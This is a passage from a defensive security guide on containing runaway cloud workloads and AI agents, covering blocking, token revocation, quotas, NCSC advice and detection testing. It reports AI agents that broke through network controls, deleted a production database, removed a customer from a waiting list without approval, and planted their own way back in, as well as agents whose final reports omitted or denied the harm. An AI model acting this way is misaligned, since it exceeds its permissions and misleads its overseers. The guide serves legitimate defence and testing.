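5. Remove the controller or template that recreates the workloads.
6. Delete the workloads.

The block has to cover everything that can add machines. An autoscaling group that build-runner has already created requests machines on its own, so denying build-runner permission to start machines would not stop the group. The responder also has to keep the group's size from changing.

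Build-runner must not be able to remove the block. On AWS, a company can use a service control policy, a rule set above its individual accounts. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* explains how to prepare one that denies a particular user every action. For build-runner, a policy that only stops it from launching machines would let its other work continue.

### Tokens that outlive the key

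Many programs use a permanent key to obtain a temporary token and then make requests with it. Cancelling the key prevents new tokens but may leave existing ones valid. If build-runner obtained a one-hour token at 02:39 and the engineer cancelled its key at 02:40, the token could work for another 59 minutes.

Temporary credentials can keep working after the S3 access grant behind them is deleted, according to a user's answer to *temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant* on AWS's forum. S3 uses the token itself to check a request, without checking whether the grant still exists. To stop the token, an incident responder has to add a rule that explicitly denies its requests.

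AWS lets a responder revoke the sessions of a role, which is a set of permissions that people and programs take on for a limited time. Revoking the sessions attaches a rule that denies everything to anyone already using the role. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the rule doesn't apply to anyone who takes on the role again afterwards. The responder should therefore close the intruder's way in before revoking the sessions, because otherwise the intruder could take on the role again.

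Revoking a role's sessions also interrupts legitimate programs that share the role. AWS recommends blocking the individual user or session, because denying everything to the role, or deleting it, cuts off everyone who uses it. Targeted blocking works well if each agent instance has its own identifier. Responders also need permission to change the role's rules, and should confirm they have it before an incident.

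The responder also has to follow the lineage forwards and suspend any identities that build-runner created, such as the new user in the miners' attack.

### Isolation, evidence and deletion

Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections while leaving it switched on. If the machine belongs to an autoscaling group, the responder should detach it first. The security company Alert Logic explains in its support guide that an isolated machine fails its health checks and the autoscaler then terminates it. This would destroy any evidence in the machine's memory.

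Experts differ on whether to isolate a machine before or after collecting evidence from it. AWS describes an automated sequence that turns on termination protection, removes the machine's cloud identity and gathers information before putting the machine behind a firewall that blocks all traffic. AWS's *Automate incident response and forensics* also places copying memory and disk before full isolation. *AWS Cloud*, a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists isolation before copying the disk.

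A machine can keep doing harm while someone copies its memory, but the copying software may be unable to reach it once it is fully isolated. With 46 similar copies, the responder can isolate most of them immediately and collect evidence from a few, including the oldest and the newest. The responder should then check the flow records to confirm that traffic has stopped, because a firewall change doesn't always cut open connections. For agents, the responder should also save the prompts and transcripts.

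Next, the responder saves a copy of the autoscaling group, deployment or scheduled job that creates the workloads, then removes the original. Of Wednesday's forty agents, release-checker created the other 39, so it could start more if the engineer stopped only those sub-agents.

The responder should check for deletion protection before deleting the machines, because the company's own response software may have switched it on, as the miners did. If the responder misses one copy and the number of copies doubles every 53 minutes, there will be 46 again in about five hours, so the block should stay on for at least a day after the last deletion. If the number doubles every day and a half, reaching 46 takes more than eight days, so the responder should watch for much longer when copies replicate slowly.

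### What waiting costs, and how a quota helps

In the earlier example of fast growth, 46 copies were running when the alarm went off. If they double every 53 minutes, the number after t minutes is

N(t) = 46 × 2^(t/53)

| Time from alarm to block | Copies without a quota | Copies with a quota of 50 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 47 | 47 |
| 15 minutes | 56 | 50 |
| 1 hour | about 100 | 50 |
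| 5 hours 34 minutes | about 3,600 | 50 |

The last row uses the time that OpenAI took on 19 July to begin stopping its evaluation runs.

If each copy occupies its own machine, the quota stops growth about six minutes after the alarm, even if no one responds. If log entries take 20 minutes to arrive, the copies reach the quota before the engineer sees the alarm.

A low quota can also prevent the alarm from going off. The alarm in this example goes off at 25 starts in an hour, but with a quota of 40, the copies would never start more than about 22 in an hour. The company should therefore set another alarm on requests that the provider refuses because the quota is full.

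The quota doesn't limit how many agent instances run on each machine, and it doesn't count copies on computers outside the account. It may also apply to each region separately, as many AWS quotas do, in which case an account could hold 1,000 machines across twenty regions. A quota on processors controls spending better than one on machines, because fifty machines with 48 processors each cost far more than fifty small ones.

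While the quota is full, legitimate jobs in the same account can't start machines either. The fifty copies also keep running until somebody stops them.

### Automatic blocking or human approval

The company could let software carry out the first three steps automatically, let it block new creation and leave the rest to a person, or require a person to approve every step. The table compares these choices for the same 46 copies, assuming that software acts after one minute and a person after an hour. A machine-hour is one machine running for one hour.

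| Response | Copies after an hour | Machine-hours used by active copies | Cost of a false alarm in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block, suspension and isolation | 47, all isolated | 1 | The service stops until someone restores it |
| Automatic block on new creation only | 47, still running | 47 | The service can't grow, and new jobs wait |
| Human approval for everything | about 100 | 70 | An engineer loses some time |

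Blocking the creation of new copies saves only about a third of the machine-hours in the first hour, because the existing copies keep running. But if nobody arrives for 5 hours 34 minutes, the copies would use about 260 machine-hours with the block and 4,600 without it. Blocking new copies is not enough if the existing ones are stealing data, because 47 of them can do serious harm in an hour.

Suppose the alarm is false and the copies are the ticket service's pods during Monday's sale. The service is running 46 of the 60 pods it needs. Automatically isolating them would end the sale. Blocking new pods would leave the service with about three-quarters of the capacity it needs, so customers would wait longer but could still buy tickets. AWS warns that its automated procedure for containing a machine can disrupt workloads and may change how an autoscaling group behaves.

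A company can compare the costs with a simple rule. Acting automatically is worthwhile if

p × D > (1 − p) × C

where p is the alarm's precision, D is the damage that acting immediately prevents, and C is the cost of acting on a false alarm. At the 7% precision in the earlier example, D has to be about 13 times C. If an automatic stop would have saved the whole $50,000 that Mandiant's accounting agent spent, it would be worthwhile as long as a mistaken stop cost less than about $3,800.

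Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends judging each defensive action by its risk to the business. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework for identifying the lowest-risk actions to automate; these actions often only advise a person. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warns that defenders who copy attackers' use of agents risk breaking things. He also says researchers still need to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low risk.

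For most companies, the following division is a reasonable start:

| What the company sees | What software should do | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual growth within the declared limit | Notify the owner | Whether to intervene |
| Growth past the declared limit, or an undeclared workload | Block new creation and page an engineer | Whether to suspend and isolate |
| Strong evidence of theft, such as use of a decoy credential | Block new creation, suspend the sessions and isolate workloads that customers don't depend on | Whether to isolate production services |

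A person should approve every deletion, because it may be impossible to undo. An automatic block is easy to lift, but it should not expire by itself, since the workloads would start multiplying again if nobody had responded to the alert.

TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a gentler automatic response for agents, a soft pause that suspends one session without crashing the agent or the systems that depend on it. This would suit an accounting agent stuck in a loop, because staff could check the agent and then resume its other work.

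These choices should change with better evidence. If more than half of a service's past alerts were real, automatic isolation may make sense even in production. If the on-call engineer reliably responds within five minutes, automatic blocking prevents little growth, because the 46 copies would have grown only to 49. Waiting for human approval also allows few extra copies when growth is slow. Copies that double every day and a half increase by about 2% in an hour.

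### Limits to set beforehand

A limit set before an incident doesn't depend on an alarm or on anyone's judgement at 02:40. Each limit also gets in the way of some legitimate work:

| Limit | What it can stop | Legitimate work it obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Quota per identity | Build-runner's forty machines | Load tests and sudden rushes of customers |
| Cap on spending or calls | An agent in a loop, or a thief using a model key | Large batch jobs, such as month-end accounting |
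| Allowed regions | Mining in regions the company doesn't use | Moving a service elsewhere during an outage |
| Allowed machine types | The DN42 agent's 48-processor machines | A team's first project that needs GPUs |
| Expiry dates | Forgotten test machines and abandoned copies | Jobs that take longer than planned |
| Limits on sub-agents | Release-checker's third round of agents | An investigation with forty separate tests |
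| Admission rules that refuse undeclared workloads | GPT-4o's "new-deployment" in the Shanghai experiment | Emergency fixes made by hand |

Cloud providers usually set quotas for a whole account or project, so a company that wants a separate quota for build-runner may have to give it its own account. A quota of ten machines would be generous for build-runner, which normally starts two or three a day. It should not be able to request a higher quota, because intruders also request increases. The ticket service needs a different limit, based on its busiest sale plus some room to grow.

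A spending cap that relies on the bill could take effect a day late. The company can send model requests through a gateway that counts each call, estimates its price and refuses further calls at the limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises the NCSC's advice of 24 November 2026 on automated attack tools, which recommends rate limits for accounts, tokens and sessions. The gateway should also count calls across all of an identity's credentials, because a limit on each token alone would do little against an intruder who can obtain fifty tokens.

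Expiry dates work better with a warning. If software notifies the owner an hour before a machine expires, a person can extend a long job. An agent should not be able to extend its own machine, because a runaway agent could then keep itself running indefinitely.

The agent platform can enforce a limit on sub-agents when it issues credentials. If release-checker is allowed ten instances, including itself, the first three sub-agents start normally, but only six of the next nine receive credentials. The owner can ask for a higher limit if the investigation needs more.

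Admission rules need an emergency exception, or engineers will find a way around them during an outage. The exception should name a person, expire within hours and set off an alert each time someone uses it. Otherwise an intruder with an engineer's account could use it unnoticed.

### Advice from the NCSC and its partners

The NCSC published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026 that formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC tells companies to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and then always to run it in a sandbox that controls which local and network resources it can reach. Prompts and the model's built-in safeguards are not enough alone.

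The NCSC's scale for network restrictions has four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside access with a locally run model. Where possible, an agent's sandbox should refuse connections by default and allow only those the task needs. Agents may escape a sandbox, so the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation, with regular checks of their settings.

The NCSC recommends keeping agents' transcripts together with logs of access and network traffic, in a form that nobody can alter. Staff should be able to examine these records in near real time and afterwards. A company may also want to run agents only during office hours at first, and allow nights and weekends once its controls have proved effective. The Sunday alarm and the Saturday break-in at Hugging Face show why this is sensible.

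The advice on attribution is that each agent should have its own identity, and that outside organisations should also be able to tell whose agent is contacting them. An agent's messages can carry identifying information, and its network address can support a reverse lookup, which gives the recipient the name registered for that address. The lookup is harder for an agent to falsify than the messages, but it identifies the owner only while the agent uses the company's addresses. A reverse lookup would probably have helped Hugging Face very little, because OpenAI's agents worked through outside sandboxes.

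The NCSC also says a company must always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. Turner reports that this may require stopping the agent's process and cutting its access to the network and the model. Cutting off a hosted model stops every copy that depends on it, including those that responders haven't found, but copies with their own weights keep running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "There's no single plug to pull" and reports that OpenAI is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

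Somebody also needs the authority to use the shutdown. Harshil Parikh of the security vendor Checkmarx says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that a person must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". A company can give the on-call engineer written permission in advance to block new workloads and suspend an agent.

NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is guidance that six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) wrote together and published on 1 May. It recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. The edition from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, includes several measures that apply directly to unexpected workloads:

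- The company regularly compares its register of agents with those running, and denies access to any agent or key that isn't registered.
- Permission that one agent passes to another has an expiry time and a record of who granted it.
- Unexpected behaviour automatically reduces an agent's permissions.
- Agents can't write to the logs, and a person reviews any request to delete them.

The agencies want companies to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval for the most serious ones. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An incident that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed in August shows why reversibility matters. According to ABC News, an AI assistant trying to book gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and then could not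 undo the change.

The guidance gives no figures for rate limits or response times, so each company must set its own. It lists sending outbound network traffic as an example of an action that needs approval. Requiring approval for every connection would make many agents useless, and staff would probably start approving requests without reading them. The NCSC's later advice is more practical because it allows agreed connections and suggests manual approval only for those outside the agreed boundaries.

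After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough," he said. The timing example supports him, since the quota stops growth at 50 copies even if nobody sees the alarm. But safeguards can also fail. OpenAI's agents broke through network controls that staff had rebuilt only days earlier, and a company needs working alarms to detect such failures.

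## Testing whether the detection works

If an alarm has never gone off, there may have been nothing to detect, or the alarm may not work. Someone may have excluded a noisy account from the logs, or an update may have broken the detection rule. A company can test the alarm by starting harmless workloads that should set it off.

Datadog Security Labs' *Launching EC2 instances* describes a ready-made test that starts unusual virtual machines in an AWS account. The test comes with Stratus Red Team, an open-source tool. Testers have to run a separate command to remove whatever a test created, as Datadog Security Labs shows for another technique.

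### Four tests a team can run safely

The numbers below suit a company whose alarm goes off at 25 starts an hour.

| Test | What the team does | Stop condition | Expected alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted burst | Starts 40 small, idle machines in ten minutes | Software deletes them after 30 minutes, or earlier if a real service needs the capacity | Hourly count |
| Harmless agent | Starts a program that launches labelled copies, doubling every ten minutes | The platform refuses the 33rd copy, and every copy shuts down within an hour | Growth rule or hourly count, and undeclared workload |
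| Test credential | Uses a credential from a network where it has never appeared | The credential expires after an hour and can only look up its own identity | New source for that identity |
| Slow test | Starts 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 machines on successive days | The team deletes all 22 at the end of the fifth day | Undeclared workload on day one, growth rule by day five |

One person, the exercise controller, gets written permission for the tests and can stop them at any hour. The tests run in an account that uses the same alarms as production but has its own quota, so forty idle test machines can't prevent the ticket service from adding machines. The test identity should first start two or three machines a day for a month, as build-runner does, to establish a baseline.

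Each planted workload carries a random code as its label, and only the controller has the list of codes. If the label were "test", the on-call engineer would know at once that the alarm wasn't real. An engineer who suspects an exercise can call the controller, but should treat the alarm as real until the controller confirms the codes.

The harmless agent's harness can run on prepared replies instead of a language model, so the agent starts the same processes as a real one but can't improvise. The platform, not the agent, has to enforce the limit of 32 copies. That limit has to be higher than the alarm's threshold, because an agent that stops at 16 copies can't set off an alarm at 25. The team should run this test once with each copy in a new pod and once with all the copies as processes on an existing machine, where only the process records would show them.

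For the credential test, the team should vary the network route and the delay before the credential is used. *CLOUDBURST* (2026), a paper on beacons planted in cloud systems, models three kinds of attacker who wait between 2 and 72 hours on average before using a stolen credential. Between 15% and 70% of them connect through Tor, a network that hides a user's address. These figures are assumptions for a simulation, not measurements of real attackers, but they give a useful range to test.

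The slow test is easy to leave out because attacks by AI agents attract attention for their speed. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that a notable share of attacks is still partly or wholly manual and that these tend to do the most damage.

### What to measure

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how detection will work in a particular company. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compares careful studies that rank the same types of intrusion-detection algorithm in different orders, and concludes that the design of the tests probably explains the differences. A company therefore needs its own figures:

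| Measure | How to calculate it | A mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Planted tests that set off the expected alarm, divided by all planted tests | Combining easy and hard tests in one figure |
| Time from first creation to alarm | From the first workload's start until a person receives the alarm | Starting the clock when the log entry arrives |
| Time from alarm to block | From that moment until the system refuses a new workload | Stopping the clock when someone opens the alert |
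| False alarms per analyst per day | Harmless alarms, divided by days and by analysts on duty | Leaving out alarms that nobody investigated |
| Share of running workloads with a known owner | Workloads whose owner confirms them, divided by all running workloads | Trusting owner tags without checking |

The last measure, the share of workloads with a confirmed owner, requires calling some of the listed owners. If 94% of workloads have an owner tag, but only 45 of the 50 owners called confirm that the workload is theirs, the real share is about 85%.

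When measuring the share of tests detected, it helps to count separately how many reached the logs, how many matched a rule, and how many produced an alert that somebody received. Suppose the logs recorded all 20 planted bursts, a rule matched 18, and the on-call engineer received an alert for 11. Reporting only the 18 would hide the seven missed alerts, a failure like the one at Hugging Face, where the evidence existed but nobody escalated it.

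Reported times should also cover every stage from detection to response. The prototype in *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (2026) takes a median of 0.046 milliseconds to find a problem, but this excludes the wait for information from the cloud provider. If that information takes five minutes to arrive, the operator waits five minutes. In ten tests on a university network of connected devices, *IoTEdu* (2025) measured an average of 12.1 seconds to detect an attack, 16.8 seconds to process the alert and one second to change the firewall. A faster detector would not have shortened the alert processing, which was the slowest stage. Tests in which the system misses the attack have no detection time, so the company should report the number of misses next to the average.

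A detection rate is hard to interpret without the number of false alarms. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large cloud company and 26 types of attack. Simple rules that look for known bad patterns found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1%. A more elaborate system, which combined related signals and used a language model for triage, found 61% with 5.8 false alarms a day.

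That system found only 17% of attacks whose types Canale had kept out of its tuning. The simulation also had near-perfect logs, and on one set of real logs the systems found an attack within their false-alarm limit only once. A company should therefore keep a few test designs secret from the staff who tune the rules. It should also send planted tests through any language model that filters alerts, because the models Canale tested removed 90% of the false alarms sent to them but also discarded 31% to 44% of the attacks.

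### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company plants 30 bursts and its alarm catches every one. If the alarm's true miss rate is m, and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − m)^30

The company can ask how high m could be before 30 detections in a row became implausible. Setting the expression equal to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If the alarm catches all 30 test bursts, it could still miss up to 9.5% of such bursts, at 95% confidence. One miss in the 30 tests raises this limit to about 15%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, a company needs 59 tests without a miss, and to show that it is below 1%, it needs 299. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation of the upper limit.

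These limits apply only to bursts like the ones tested. If the team runs thirty identical bursts on a Tuesday afternoon, it learns little about detection on a Sunday night, when a different engineer is on call. The team should therefore vary the time, region and size of the bursts, and the identity used to launch them.

Repeated tests can also interfere with each other. Because Palo Alto Networks' Cortex holds back repeat alerts for five days, a second burst on the next day could look like a miss. Running 30 bursts with one identity would take almost five months, so it is quicker to use several. The team should remove planted bursts from the data used to calculate each baseline, as it would real incidents.

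### Rebuilding past incidents

A team can plant only the faults it has thought of, but it can get ideas for others from reports of real incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents as offline simulations. AI agents search for reports, check each one against the most detailed source they can open, and record the cause given in the report. Another agent builds two versions of the situation, one with that cause and a matched control without it. An agent from a different AI company reviews both. The models under test then attempt the same task in each version, and ordinary code checks the final state to see whether they did any harm.

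A coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database. In the rebuilt version of this incident, the project's tests use the production database, so an agent that runs them to check its work deletes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents and built 108 replications of 96 of them. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. The team reports reproducing the harm in 89% of replications, but the five models did so in only 57 of the 108 (53%) in the main runs. The other 39 successful replications came after the team tried older or weaker models, allowed more steps or added missing details.

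Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test, 62 involved no attacker. A test programme should therefore include ordinary faults, such as a retry loop, as well as simulated intruders. Testers should score the results from logs rather than from agents' own accounts, because in 77 of 136 harmful runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

In one replication of the start of the Hugging Face incident, researchers ran 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they couldn't finish. The agents' configuration listed a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 stuck agents asked for help on it, the first after 62 seconds. When the configuration listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted. A company could set up a similar board in its own exercise and check whether the first message raises an alarm.

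Each replication cost about $3.28, including runs with all five models. Rerunning the existing set on one model cost between $0.54 and $47, so a company could do so whenever it changes the model behind its agents. These figures are list prices for using the models and exclude the researchers' time. With few runs, the harm rate remains very uncertain. By the formula Wang and colleagues use, which is slightly more cautious than the one above, a model that causes no harm in 30 runs could still have a harm rate as high as 11%.

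The ten cloud-operations replications use mock cloud tools, programs that imitate a provider's replies. A request to a mock tool creates no machine, so the provider logs no creation event, no quota applies and no autoscaler reacts. These replications can show that an agent would make a harmful request, but not whether an alarm would go off or how quickly. The cloud version of the Kiro deletion was among the 12 replications that no model reproduced, mostly because the reports leave out what led up to the harm. To test its alarms, a company could take a mistake that its agent does repeat and send the same requests to a real but empty cloud account.

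The matched control is also worth copying. The team can launch forty undeclared machines one night and forty approved, declared ones the next. If both bursts get the same response, the alarm is reacting only to the number of machines.

### An authorised attack by an AI agent

*Can AI Attack the Cloud?* describes an experiment by Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. The team built Zealot, a group of AI agents in which a supervisor assigns work to three specialists, and put it in an isolated Google Cloud environment with deliberate misconfigurations. They gave Zealot a single instruction, to copy sensitive data out of a database, and it succeeded.

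Unit 42's account gives no measured time, number of runs or model names. daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, which summarises a report by the news site Dark Reading, gives a time of two to three minutes from first access to data theft. With a log delay of five minutes, the average on AWS, the data would be stolen before the first log entry arrived.

Zealot sometimes fixated on a network address that a person could see was irrelevant, and staff had to intervene when it got stuck in a loop. Heath Renfrow of the recovery company Fenix24 says in SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42* that the experiment shows AI applying known techniques to a "pre-weakened environment", not hacking autonomously in the wild.

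In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) describe a slower, real intrusion investigated by Unit 42, in which an attacker used AI agents to breach a company's network within hours. The Japanese technology site ITmedia reports in *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌* that the attack took under ten hours, while people would normally need about two weeks. Even with a 20-minute log delay, a company would have plenty of time to respond to an attack lasting ten hours. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. A company can plan for both speeds by using alarms for the slower attack and preventive limits for one that takes three minutes.

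Renfrow's objection matters less if a company copies the set-up to test its own alarms. The planted weaknesses are then useful, because they let the agent get far enough to reach the later alarms. An authorised exercise needs a few precautions:

- The environment holds invented data and has no route to production or the internet, except to the model through a controlled gateway.
- Written permission names the accounts, the hours and the person who can stop the exercise.
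- The agent's credentials work only inside the environment and expire when the exercise ends.
- The team writes down the expected alarms beforehand. Unit 42 lists eight alerts for Zealot's behaviour but doesn't report which ones went off, or when.
- Afterwards, the team deletes the whole environment. Zealot gave itself a way to get back in without being told to, and a partial clean-up could miss something like that.

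### A checklist for an outsider

An auditor, insurer or board member can judge the detection without being able to write a rule. The numbers here are reasonable starting points, not an industry standard. The detection is adequate if:

1. Someone outside the detection team keeps the list of planted tests, and the company's results match it.
2. The company has run at least 59 varied bursts without a miss, or states how high its miss rate could be.
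3. An alarm has caught each of the other tests, including copies on a machine that was already running.
4. The slowest alarm and block in the tests still came before the damage the company says it can't accept.
5. Each analyst gets no more than about ten false alarms a day, and ten closed alarms picked at random all have a written explanation.
6. At least 95% of running workloads have a known owner, and the outsider has called a sample of the owners.
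7. The engineer on duty has blocked new workloads during a night or weekend test without waiting for approval.
8. The company repeats the tests whenever it changes its logs, its rules or the models behind its agents.
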